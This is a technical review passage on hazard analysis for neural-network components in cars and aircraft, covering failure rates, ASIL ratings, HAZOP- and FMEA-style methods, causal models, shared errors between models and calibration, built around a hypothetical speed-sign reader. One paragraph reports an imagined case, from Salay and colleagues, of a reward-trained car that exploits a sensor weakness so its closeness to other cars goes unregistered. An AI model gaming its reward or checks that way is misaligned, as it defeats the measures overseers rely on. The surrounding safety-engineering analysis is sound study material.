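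Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that their figures apply to one intersection and one simple controller. The simulation used no real neural network, and the cars' positions came from the simulator with some sensor error added. The longest delay was about 0.6 seconds, much shorter than some measured for language models. Because the researchers chose how often each distortion occurred, the study does not measure how often a real network would produce it. If a network detects phantom cars ten times as often as it misses real ones, the phantoms could cause more collisions despite their lower multiplier.

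### Why frequency is harder

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the failure rates manufacturers quote for hardware do not apply to AI, because software fails systematically, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. Software engineers therefore rarely measure a failure rate. Instead, they follow stricter development rules for more dangerous functions and trust that fewer mistakes will remain. Khlaaf doubts that this is enough for a neural network, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She calls estimating likelihood an open problem.

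Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, agrees that a trained network fails systematically but thinks it can still have a failure probability. The network always produces the same output for the same image, but the images arrive more or less at random. The failure probability is then the share of images the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each image occurs. This definition is sound, but it makes the probability depend on the roads as well as the network, so a figure measured in Spain may be useless in Norway.

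The remaining difficulty is the amount of testing. Suppose a network fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 perfect trials, engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 3 in 1,000. The same formula gives the number of perfect trials they need for a given target:

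| Target | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (finding the runway) | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (estimating height) | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion (pitch angle) | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the requirement for the height estimate from 30 million trials to about 47 million.

A fleet of cars that passes a million signs a day could collect 30 million trials in a month. But someone would have to know the correct speed limit for every sign, and updating the network would restart the count. The trials must also represent the conditions in which the network will work, because 30 million signs in sunshine provide almost no evidence about how it performs in snow.

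Durand and colleagues describe a test set of 3,488 images for their runway detector. Even if the network passed on every image and each image were an independent trial, its failure probability could still be as high as 1 in 1,160. However, the images come from only nine flights, and pictures from one landing resemble each other, so a perfect score would be weaker evidence than this figure suggests.

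Durand and colleagues therefore search for failures instead of waiting for them. They describe each approach by a few numbers, such as the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and generate images in a simulator. An algorithm tests the network at a few points, estimates the boundary between success and failure, and picks the next points near it. It then estimates the probability of failure by weighting the failure region by how often an aircraft would be there. This method needs far fewer tests than random sampling. In a deliberately shortened demonstration with 33 tests, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the target. Durand and colleagues suggest retraining the network, or using it only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target.

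The method finds weaknesses well but is less convincing as proof of a very low failure rate, because it can find only failures that the simulator reproduces and that depend on the chosen parameters. If the network fails on runways with fresh tyre marks, and nobody included those marks, the estimate will be too low.

### From a system target to a requirement on the network

Few networks could meet a target failure rate of 1 in 10 million for a single image. They may not have to, because the target applies to the whole system. Engineers can work backwards from it to calculate the failure rate the network needs to meet.

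Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a failure of the warning is only minor. After Pai divides the permitted risk among the components, the part that contains the network may miss no more than 2 in 10,000 signs. It examines 12 images of each sign and gives a warning if the network detects the sign in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the chance of failing on one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

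P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai allows the network to miss at most 10% of images, at which rate the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000. Testers would need at least 26,393 independent images to check the 10% figure with the precision Pai wants.

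The example comes from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, who required five detections out of 12 and let the network miss up to 19% of images. Pai criticises them for using an approximate formula with little justification. The exact formula, applied to their figures, gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai's own calculation assumes that the images are independent, but successive images from a video are not. Pai acknowledges this and says that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to check whether a network meets them. This restriction matters because a network that always misses the same tenth of signs would meet the 10% requirement but miss 500 times as many signs as the system target allows. By the 3/n rule, checking that target directly would take about 15,000 signs without a miss. Pai also leaves out false alarms and notes that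 this makes the requirements too optimistic.

A safer approach is to write the requirement for a sequence of images from the start. For the sign reader, suppose the team decides that a car arriving at 80 km/h must pass a 50 sign at no more than 60. The calculation then goes backwards through the system:

1. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car has to begin braking at least 54 metres before the sign.
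2. The limit should arrive 75 metres before the sign, so the car can travel another 21 metres without it. This takes 0.94 seconds, or 28 images.
3. If the tracking software needs ten correct readings before it reports a limit, the network may fail on no more than 18 of those 28 images.

Nineteen or more failures in this window are a hazardous pattern. If the team wants the pattern to occur at fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs, it can run the network on 30,000 recorded approaches and check that the pattern never appears. The approaches still have to be independent of one another, but images from the same approach can be correlated.

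Requirements of this kind should also agree with one another. Abbaspour and colleagues derive a list of requirements for a network that recognises whether a car is on a motorway. At least 99% of its classifications must be correct, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a new confidence score five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score comes with a classification, 1% of them would be 1,800 errors. The network could meet both accuracy requirements only if all its errors fell in one unbroken run that counted as a single false classification, and that run could last six minutes. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, but a supplier would have to ask which of the two limits applies.

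### A hazard in a component rated QM

A QM rating covers only malfunctions, not functional insufficiencies, so a component with that rating can still be dangerous. Some engineers assume it can't be and leave it out of the safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to correct this mistake.

Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of hands-off driving, in which the car steers on motorways while the driver keeps watching the road. In their scenario, a car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, and the network misidentifies the road as the motorway. The car offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate this S2, E2 and C2.

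The sum is 6, so QM is correct according to the paper's table. But the paper justifies the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. In the table, the rating is QM because exposure is low. The same hazard would be an A at E3 and a B at E4, and either exposure level could easily apply to somebody who commutes on such a road. The driver's contribution belongs under controllability, and the paper notes that drivers may not know where the feature is safe to use, which undermines its rating. If that makes the situation hard to control, the class should be C3, and the hazard becomes an A even at low exposure.

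The hands-off example also falls outside the paper's general argument, because its severity and controllability are both 2. Abbaspour and colleagues observe that a hazard rated no higher than 1 on both is always QM, whatever its exposure, and they place the overlooked hazards in this group.

Their conclusion holds despite these problems. Under ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, the team has to estimate the remaining risk if severity and controllability are both above zero, even if exposure is low. It then compares that risk with a limit that it has justified, for example that the feature must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The hands-off case clearly needs this step, but it is unknown whether the risk would exceed the limit, because Abbaspour and colleagues simply assume that it is too high.

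### Ranking the sign reader's rows

The team can now rank the sign reader's four categories, listing wrong limits that are too high separately from those that are too low. An ASIL formally applies only to malfunctions, but here the letters rank the rows whatever caused the failure. The classes are illustrative.

| Row | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended function: 80 reported in a 30 zone | S3: the car may hit a pedestrian at high speed | E4: most trips include streets with people nearby | C2: the driver can feel the car accelerate and brake | C |
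| Loss of function: a missed 50 sign | S3: as above | E3: people are sometimes on the road just after the sign | C2: an attentive driver sees the village | B |
| Unintended function: 30 reported on a fast road | S2: the car behind may hit this one | E4: other cars often follow closely | C2: the driver behind can usually brake in time | B |
| Delayed response: the car is still doing 70 at a 50 sign | S3: the car may hit a pedestrian | E2: somebody has to be on the road in the next 47 metres | C1: the car is already slowing down | QM |
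| Degraded performance: accuracy falls from 95% to 92% | Depends on the individual mistakes | As for those mistakes | As for those mistakes | C, from the worst of them |

Degraded performance has no severity of its own, so it should take the highest severity rating among the failures it makes more common. It raises the number of wrong or missing limits from 50 to 80 in every 1,000 changes.

Here a false speed limit of 80 ranks as worse than a missed sign, whereas in the simulated crossings missing a car was worse than detecting one that wasn't there. The order differs because a car that misses a sign just keeps its old speed, while a car that fails to detect another car may drive straight into it.

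Teams can also use the ratings to judge which design changes are worth making. The braking cap already recommended for new limits might reduce a false 30 on a fast road to S1 and C1, which lowers its rating from B to QM. Small disagreements about a class can also change the rating. A team that considers a missed sign easy to control would choose C1 and rate the hazard A, so the worksheet should record the reason for each class next to the rating.

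Frequency needs a separate column that gives the measured rate and its upper bound. Suppose the sign reader makes no dangerous misreadings in 3,000 test signs from 30 zones but misses 60 of 3,000 signs showing a speed limit of 50. The misreading could still happen on up to 1 in 1,000 signs, while the omission happens on about 1 in 50. The team should probably work on the omission first, even though its severity letter is lower, and keep testing for the misreading.

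The delayed response ranks last, but the team cannot delete its row. Its severity and controllability are both above zero, so ISO 21448 still requires an estimate of the remaining risk. A long enough overload also turns the delay into a missing limit, which is rated B.

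## Tracing failures to data, training and hardware

The causes in the sign reader's worksheet are still guesses, such as "a type of sign that is rare in the training data". To check them, engineers have to trace a wrong output back to something in the data, the training or the hardware.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that machine learning introduces new kinds of fault but no new kinds of failure. The new faults are defects in the training set, learning algorithm or network structure, none of which a programmed component has. They say such defects can only raise the component's error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software mostly fails in the same way, so they conclude that ISO 26262's existing advice on failure analysis still applies.

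The first half of the claim has good support. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners about problems they had met, followed by a survey of another 21 developers. For 13 of the taxonomy's 15 fault categories, at least half of the surveyed developers had experienced an example.

The second half is attractive because the cruise control receives the same "80" whether a programmer made a typo or an annotator mislabelled a photograph. It also covers some strange behaviour. In an example imagined by Salay and colleagues, a car is trained with rewards and penalised for driving too close to other cars. It learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Salay and colleagues trace this to a fault in the reward, which ISO 26262 can already handle.

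An output can be correct but late. Training can cause this too, since a model that learned from long explanations will tend to write long ones, which take more time to generate.

An error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. A fault in the training set could cause a network to miss every sign at roadworks, rather than occasional signs in many places, without raising its error rate.

The claim also concerns only faults, although a network makes mistakes even when nothing has broken. Salay and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, may be impossible to specify fully. *The Safety Shell* cites an investigation of disengagements, in which automated driving ended and a person took over. The investigation attributed 69% of them to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults.

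In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) propose a new class of failure called a reasoning failure. They say that differences between the training data and the data in use often trigger it. This is a new kind of cause rather than a new kind of failure, because the rest of the car still receives a wrong output. The chance of such a failure changes with the conditions, so they estimate the difference between the two sets of data while the vehicle is driving and update the calculated risk.

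The 2017 claim therefore works fairly well for the effects column if the analyst adds timing, but it helps little with the causes column.

### Guide words for an underwater vehicle

Several teams have adapted older methods to search for the causes of failures. Khlaaf warns that such adaptations often lose the context in which safety engineers use the originals, and lack the detail others would need to apply them. A useful test of each method is therefore whether it finds anything a competent team would otherwise have missed.

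Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose a method called HILLS. It works as follows:

1. Divide the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the development process and the inside of the network.
2. Divide each level into nodes, such as data transmission, labelling or feature extraction.
3. Apply guide words to each node to suggest deviations.
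4. For each deviation, record the hazard, its causes, any security threats and possible mitigations.
5. Look for links between entries at different levels.

At the two lower levels, Qi and colleagues write "latent hazard", because a bad label cannot hurt anyone until a network that learned from it controls a machine. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find a dock. These rows come from the three levels:

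| Level | Deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | Erratic trajectory, because the current pushes the vehicle about | The camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a labelling mistake | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Wrong feature extraction | Lost image information | An unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image data | Choose a more suitable type of pooling |

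Some guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which could mean too little water in chemical engineering, now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). "Incapable" would be useful for the sign reader, because some photographs show signs too dirty for an annotator to read.

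The labelling row is less useful because its cause repeats its deviation. The analyst needs to know why the labeller made the mistake. Perhaps the instructions did not cover temporary signs.

The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest connecting entries that share a guide word, such as "no action" and "no localisation", but concede that experts may choose different words for the same problem. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes and effects by probabilities. They give only illustrative probabilities and describe applying the network in practice as an open challenge.

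The case study produced new guide words and causes specific to machine learning. However, Qi and colleagues did not have a second team analyze the same vehicle using an ordinary HAZOP, so nobody knows how many of those causes the older method would have found.

### Training as a production line

Car factories use a version of FMEA that examines how a product is made. Each row of the analysis covers a step in the process, such as tightening a bolt. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply this approach to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Torc, which develops autonomous vehicles, published the method in 2025.

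The table's rows follow eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model; and analysing feedback from its use. For each step, the team lists possible failures, causes and controls. It then multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number, so scores of 8, 3 and 7 would give 168. This number can mislead, because a failure with a severity of 9 and a frequency of 2 ranks the same as one with a severity of 3 and a frequency of 6 if both are equally hard to detect.

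One row from the paper reads:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases |
| Control | Standard procedures for cleaning data |

The method also covers delays during development. If data collection takes too long, the model may learn from photographs taken in the wrong season.

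Teams should check the ready-made entries before copying them. In the next two rows, the control for incorrect data scaling is to automate feature engineering (choosing and constructing a model's inputs), and the control for inadequate feature engineering is to document every transformation. These controls would make more sense swapped.

Surprisingly, none of the eleven steps is labelling, although a network that learns from labelled photographs depends on its labels. Label errors are mentioned only in a remark about preprocessing. The sign reader's team would have to add a twelfth step for labelling or take the labelling rows from HILLS.

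Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept showing the method's benefits to future work. Until one exists, the method is best treated as a checklist. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests a useful extra column for observable signals. For labelling, the signal might be the share of unlabelled signs in a random sample of photographs.

### From a weak step to a wrong output

HILLS and the ML FMEA put causes next to effects without explaining much about how one leads to the other. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, fills in the steps between them:

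1. Something in development is inadequate. For example, the training data leave out part of the operating domain.
2. The model therefore lacks a property it needs, such as the ability to generalise. This is an insufficiency.
3. A particular input, called a triggering condition, exposes the insufficiency, and the model makes an error.
4. The checks that follow the model do not compensate for the error, and the system fails.

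Burton follows Avižienis and colleagues in treating the network's wrong output as an error within the larger system. The system fails only if nothing catches that error.

Burton's example is a pedestrian detector. One row deals with false negatives, which are pedestrians the detector misses:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | False negatives |
| Insufficiency | Lack of generalisation |
| Causes | An incomplete specification; too little human oversight for the amount of data |
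| Measure during design, and how to assess it | A balanced training set; coverage of the operating domain |
| Measure during operation, and how to assess it | Comparison with other sensor data; diagnostic coverage |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that a measure detects. If a network's error rate is e and a check has coverage d, and the system handles every detected error safely, the remaining failure rate is:

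e × (1 − d)

Suppose the sign reader misses 20 of 1,000 signs and a digital map reveals 10 of the misses. The map's coverage is 50%, and the remaining failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If the other 10 are temporary signs missing from the map, its coverage of temporary signs is zero. The team should therefore calculate coverage separately for each cause.

Burton's model shows more clearly which link each measure is meant to break. It is still a framework with a worked example, and Burton calls for empirical research to establish the links.

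Burton also proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, should refer to a causal model. The published specification contains one, which ISO uses to explain the sources of functional insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. The relevant chapter covers the chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. The specification also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset.

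Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how this might work for a system very like the sign reader. The car has to recognise stop signs on British roads, and the network must detect them in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. From this and related requirements, Hawkins derives requirements for the data:

| Requirement | What the team did |
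|---|---|
| Images must represent those from the car's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Signs must be ones found on British roads | Used German photographs and removed the irrelevant signs |
| Each label must enclose the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the annotators and checked a random sample |
| Every type of sign must have the same number of examples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
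| Examples must cover every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images where there was too little heavy rain |

Each row describes work that can cause a failure if the team does it badly, and two of the solutions are questionable. Removing German signs does not add any British signs missing from the photographs. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the numbers, but the network can no longer tell those signs apart. That may be harmless for deer and toads, but merging speed limits would be dangerous.

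The last requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 43 classes of sign, so covering every combination for every class would take at least 74,304 images, but the dataset contains only about 52,000. Some combinations never occur, but many of the others will have no real example.

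Neither document compares the causal approach with another method, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more hazards. Its advantage over the other two methods is that a reader can see which link each piece of evidence supports.

### The Bosch checklist

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, provide the most useful list of causes for a network that interprets images. They work at Bosch, the car parts supplier, and describe fourteen "safety concerns", meaning sources of functional insufficiencies, in four groups. Most of them translate easily into questions about the sign reader:

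| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| The open world | Does the description of the operating domain mention roadworks? Do the data include rare signs? Have signs changed since training? |
| Data preparation | Did annotators label every sign correctly? Are near-identical images in both the training and test sets? Do the data favour certain places? Did a different camera take the training images? |
| The network | Does training treat dangerous mistakes as more serious than harmless ones? Does a small change to the image change the reading? Is the network's confidence reliable? Can engineers explain its mistakes? |
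| Evaluation | Do the tests give most weight to mistakes that affect safety? Does the trained network do what its designers intended, or only what they specified? |

Abrecht and colleagues start from the causes of failures because the same wrong output may need different remedies. A network might miss a stop sign because the sign carries a specially designed sticker, or because the training data contained no similar sign. Adding more photographs of ordinary stop signs would not fix either problem.

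Labelling errors can corrupt the tests as well as the training data. If annotators ignore temporary signs in both the training and test images, the network will learn to ignore them, and the test will count "no sign" as correct. However, Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of label noise may help a network to generalise.

The list grew from nine concerns to fourteen after discussions among safety experts. That is a reasonable way to build a checklist, but Abrecht and colleagues did not test whether analysts who use it find more causes.

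### Broken neurons

Burton, Hawkins, and Abrecht and colleagues leave hardware faults to other analyses. Researchers studied these faults in neural networks long before cars used them to read signs. They asked what happens when a neuron, one of the network's computing units, stops working or loses a connection.

*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) reviews this work and describes a network that tolerates intermittent faults in its hardware and communications. A network can often lose a small part without much effect because it spreads what it has learned over many neurons and connections and does not need exact arithmetic. Engineers can test this by breaking connections or randomly changing weights. Salay and colleagues include such fault injection among the ISO 26262 techniques that still work for neural networks.

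A network's tolerance depends on the size of the error, though. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number. If the weight is 0.5 and the last bit flips, it changes by about 0.00000006. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could easily ruin the output. Memory that corrects flipped bits and checks that every weight is within its normal range both protect against this.

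These methods are valuable for hardware errors, but they rarely explain why a network misreads a sign, because in most cases every neuron is working as training left it. Similarly, Salay and colleagues regard a neuron that randomly changes its connection as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Breaking neurons one at a time shows how well the network withstands damage, but not what the undamaged network failed to learn, and there is rarely a single neuron that represents "temporary sign".

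Pai therefore separates the two causes in a fault tree, a diagram that works down from a failure to the events that could produce it. Random hardware failure has its own branch, apart from insufficient performance by the network. If the branches have probabilities h and m and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − m) ≈ h + m

If the probability of failure were 1 in 10 million for the hardware and 1 in 100 for the network (both invented values), hardware would account for about 0.001% of the total, so better hardware would make no noticeable difference.

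To investigate a single failure, engineers can replay the recorded image through a verified copy of the network on another computer. If the copy makes the same mistake, the car's processor and memory are very unlikely to be the cause. If it reads the sign correctly, the hardware may be at fault, although tiny differences in arithmetic between processors can also change a borderline reading.

### A missed sign at roadworks

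In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 80 km/h passes a temporary 50 km/h speed limit sign at dusk, and the network outputs "no sign" throughout.

**The camera and computer** are the easiest to check. The recorded images show the sign clearly, and the network gives the same result on another computer. But the training photographs came from a different camera, which makes orange look redder. Engineers can photograph the same sign with both cameras. If the network reads the sign only in the training camera's pictures, the change of camera contributes to the failure.

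The training images contain 100,000 signs, of which 200 are temporary. Annotators left 80 of these unlabelled because their instructions covered only permanent signs. Training treats unlabelled signs as background, so it penalises the network for detecting them.

**Data coverage** is also poor. All 120 labelled temporary signs appear in daylight.

**The training objective**, the score that training optimizes, does little to make the network learn such a small group. Abrecht and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, a standard objective for classification, takes no account of which mistakes are dangerous. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and training minimizes it.

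Even if annotators had labelled all 200 temporary signs, raising p for them from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the average loss by only 200 × ln(9) / 100,000, or 0.0044. Raising p for the other 99,800 signs from 0.980 to 0.985 would reduce it by 0.0051. A small improvement on ordinary signs therefore reduces the average loss more than learning to read the temporary ones. Counting each temporary sign ten times would increase the reduction from learning them to 0.044.

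Engineers can check every fact so far by looking at the images, the labels or the formula. It is harder to show that these weaknesses made the network miss the sign. Engineers cannot read this from the weights, so they have to change something and retrain the network.

A single retraining run proves little because, as Salay and colleagues note, training can give a different result even with the same data. Engineers might therefore train five networks with the old labels and five with corrected ones. Suppose all five networks trained with the old labels miss the sign, but only one of the others does. If the labels made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only 1 time in 42, so the result is fairly good evidence that the missing labels make such misses more likely.

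Retraining still does not prove that the label errors caused this miss. The retrained networks are different networks, and the one in the car might have missed the sign even if it had been trained on perfect labels. The causes also overlap, because correcting the labels raises the number of usable examples from 120 to 200, which improves coverage. If changing the training objective would also have fixed the problem, the miss has no single root cause.

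The worksheet should record how far the evidence goes for each link:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The car's computer did not cause the miss | Another computer gives the same result | Very likely |
| Annotators left 80 temporary signs unlabelled | Inspection of the training images | Confirmed |
| No labelled temporary sign appears at dusk | Inspection of the training images | Confirmed |
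| The change of camera contributed | Photographs of the same sign with both cameras | Open until engineers run the test |
| Missing labels make such misses more likely | Ten training runs | Supported |
| The training objective contributed | Calculation only | Plausible |
| Missing labels caused this particular miss | No direct test | Unproven |

Before settling the last row, the team can correct the labels, collect photographs at dusk with the new camera and give temporary signs more weight in training. It should then test the new network on temporary signs from roadworks that do not appear in the training data, with labels that a separate group has checked.

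## Hazards the categories do not capture

All four categories describe an output that is missing, uncalled for, too poor or too late. Machine learning may create no new kinds of failure, as Salay and colleagues argue, but a network can help cause an accident without failing. Analysts who find a hazard that seems to fit no category should first try hard to fit it into one, because often a category does apply and the definition of the function needs correcting.

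### Accurate outputs that cause harm

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes four ways a learned component's output can lead the whole system into a hazardous state. It distinguishes accurate outputs from those with error. It also distinguishes expected outputs, which match what engineers required and saw in validation, from unexpected ones.

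| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but road workers have removed that marking and its traces no longer bound a lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require it to bank right |
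| Unexpected with error | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Smith and colleagues set three separate limits, so an output can be accurate and still hazardous. The accuracy bounds define how close an output must be to the best possible answer. The requirement sets how much error is acceptable in operation, and an output with more error has failed. The safety threshold depends on what the whole system can tolerate, so it may be stricter than the other two.

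Suppose a network measures the distance to a stop line, and a pedestrian crossing begins 1 metre beyond the line. A measurement counts as "accurate" if it is within 2 metres of the true distance, and the requirement allows an error of up to 5 metres.

| Error in the distance | Accurate? | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres too long | Yes | Met | Safe |
| 1.5 metres too long | Yes | Met | Unsafe |
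| 4 metres too long | No | Met | Unsafe |
| 7 metres too long | No | Failed | Unsafe |
| 3 metres too short | No | Met | Safe |

An overestimate of 1.5 metres puts the car on the crossing, but an analyst who looks only for failures will not record it. Tightening the requirement to 1 metre for overestimates fixes this, because the same error then counts as degraded performance.

The removed lane marking also fits in the worksheet, as an unintended function. The marking no longer bounds a lane, so there was no reason to output a distance to it, just as there was no reason to output a limit of 80 when the network read a sticker on a lorry. The distance is accurate only if the function is defined as "measure the distance to the nearest marking", which is not the function the car needs.

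The hazard in the aircraft example is harder to identify. When two aircraft meet head-on and one banks left while the other banks right, both turn towards the same side and may collide. The first aircraft should have banked right, so its left bank is also an unintended function. But to record this hazard, an analyst has to know the rule that both aircraft should turn right and imagine the other pilot obeying it. Asking "what if the aircraft turns when it should not?" would not lead the analyst to do either.

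An accurate output can lead to a hazard that fits none of the categories. Suppose the sign reader correctly and promptly reports a limit of 80 on an icy road, the cruise control accelerates to 80 and the car skids. An analyst could rightly record this as the loss of a new cruise control function, "choose a speed that suits the road", but that entry belongs in the car's analysis. The network's own analysis has no category for the hazard, although ISO 21448 covers it as a functional insufficiency.

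The distinction between expected and unexpected outputs is less useful in a worksheet, since an output stops being unexpected once someone writes it down. Smith and colleagues see little difference in the effects, but they draw the distinction because engineers can mostly prevent the expected modes during development and have to rely more on detecting and recovering from the unexpected ones in use. They tested none of this on a real system, and they say their list is "not intended to be complete".

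### Networks that make the same mistake

A second copy of a network repeats the first one's errors, so a carmaker might buy two networks that read speed-limit signs from different suppliers and accept a limit only when their outputs match. But if both suppliers trained on similar photographs, both networks may misread an unfamiliar 30 sign as 80, and the car will accept the wrong limit.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this problem in language models that judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

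p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models are both wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. This overlap can reach at most 5%, when the better model is wrong only on claims the other also gets wrong. A correlation of 0.26 between their errors gives an overlap of 2.2%, and 0.36 gives 2.9%.

Those two correlations come from the study, which paired 15 models from five families. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual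 pairs, so a buyer would do better to measure a particular pair's errors than to rely on the models having different makers.

Voting among many models has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's score, but they cannot fully explain the result, because 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

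More accurate models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate or shared a developer or architecture.

Engineers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. Engineers can detect those 6 shared errors from the contradictions, but the other 4 look the same as agreement on the truth.

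Each network's incorrect output of 80 is an unintended function, and the failure of the comparison that should have caught it is a loss of function. The categories therefore cover every part of the event, but the worksheet has no place for the combination, because each row describes one failure and assumes that the safeguards in the next column still work. The comparison needs its own row, with "both networks agree on a wrong limit" as the deviation and shared training data as a possible cause.

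### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A network's confidence is calibrated if the network is right as often as the confidence implies. The National Academies give the example of a component that predicts where a pedestrian might go next. If it gives sets of destinations a probability of 0.99, such sets must contain the true destination 99% of the time.

Suppose the sign reader reports 99% confidence in each of 1,000 readings and gets 950 right. A cruise control designed around the 99% figure would allow for about 10 wrong speed limits but receive 50. If the reported confidence were accurate, chance would seldom produce more than about 17. The wrong limits already count as unintended functions, but the confidence is overstated for the 950 correct readings too, and this can't be detected from any single reading.

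The functions defined for the sign reader do not include confidence. The analyst should add one, F5, "Report confidence", and require, for example, that at least 98.5% of readings reported with 99% confidence are correct. A shortfall then counts as degraded performance, even if the network never performed better. Confidence that is too low leads to loss of function instead. If the network is right 99% of the time but reports 90% confidence, a strict threshold will turn good readings into "unknown".

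An average can mislead here too. If the network is right on 899 of 900 clear-day readings and 91 of 100 in snow, its overall accuracy matches its stated confidence of 99%, but a driver in snow should not rely on that figure because accuracy there is only 91%. The National Academies recommend measuring calibration separately in each scenario. They add that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data closely match what the component will encounter in use.

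This gap is in the list of functions, and one extra row closes it.

### People who stop checking

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes how confident text leads people to skip checks. A network that is usually right can have the same effect even if it is not overconfident.

A more accurate network can make a car slightly more dangerous if drivers trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, one network misreads 10 of every 1,000 road signs, and its drivers watch closely enough to catch 90% of the mistakes, so they miss 1. A second network misreads only 2 of every 1,000, but its drivers have learned to trust it and catch 40% of the mistakes, so they miss 1.2.

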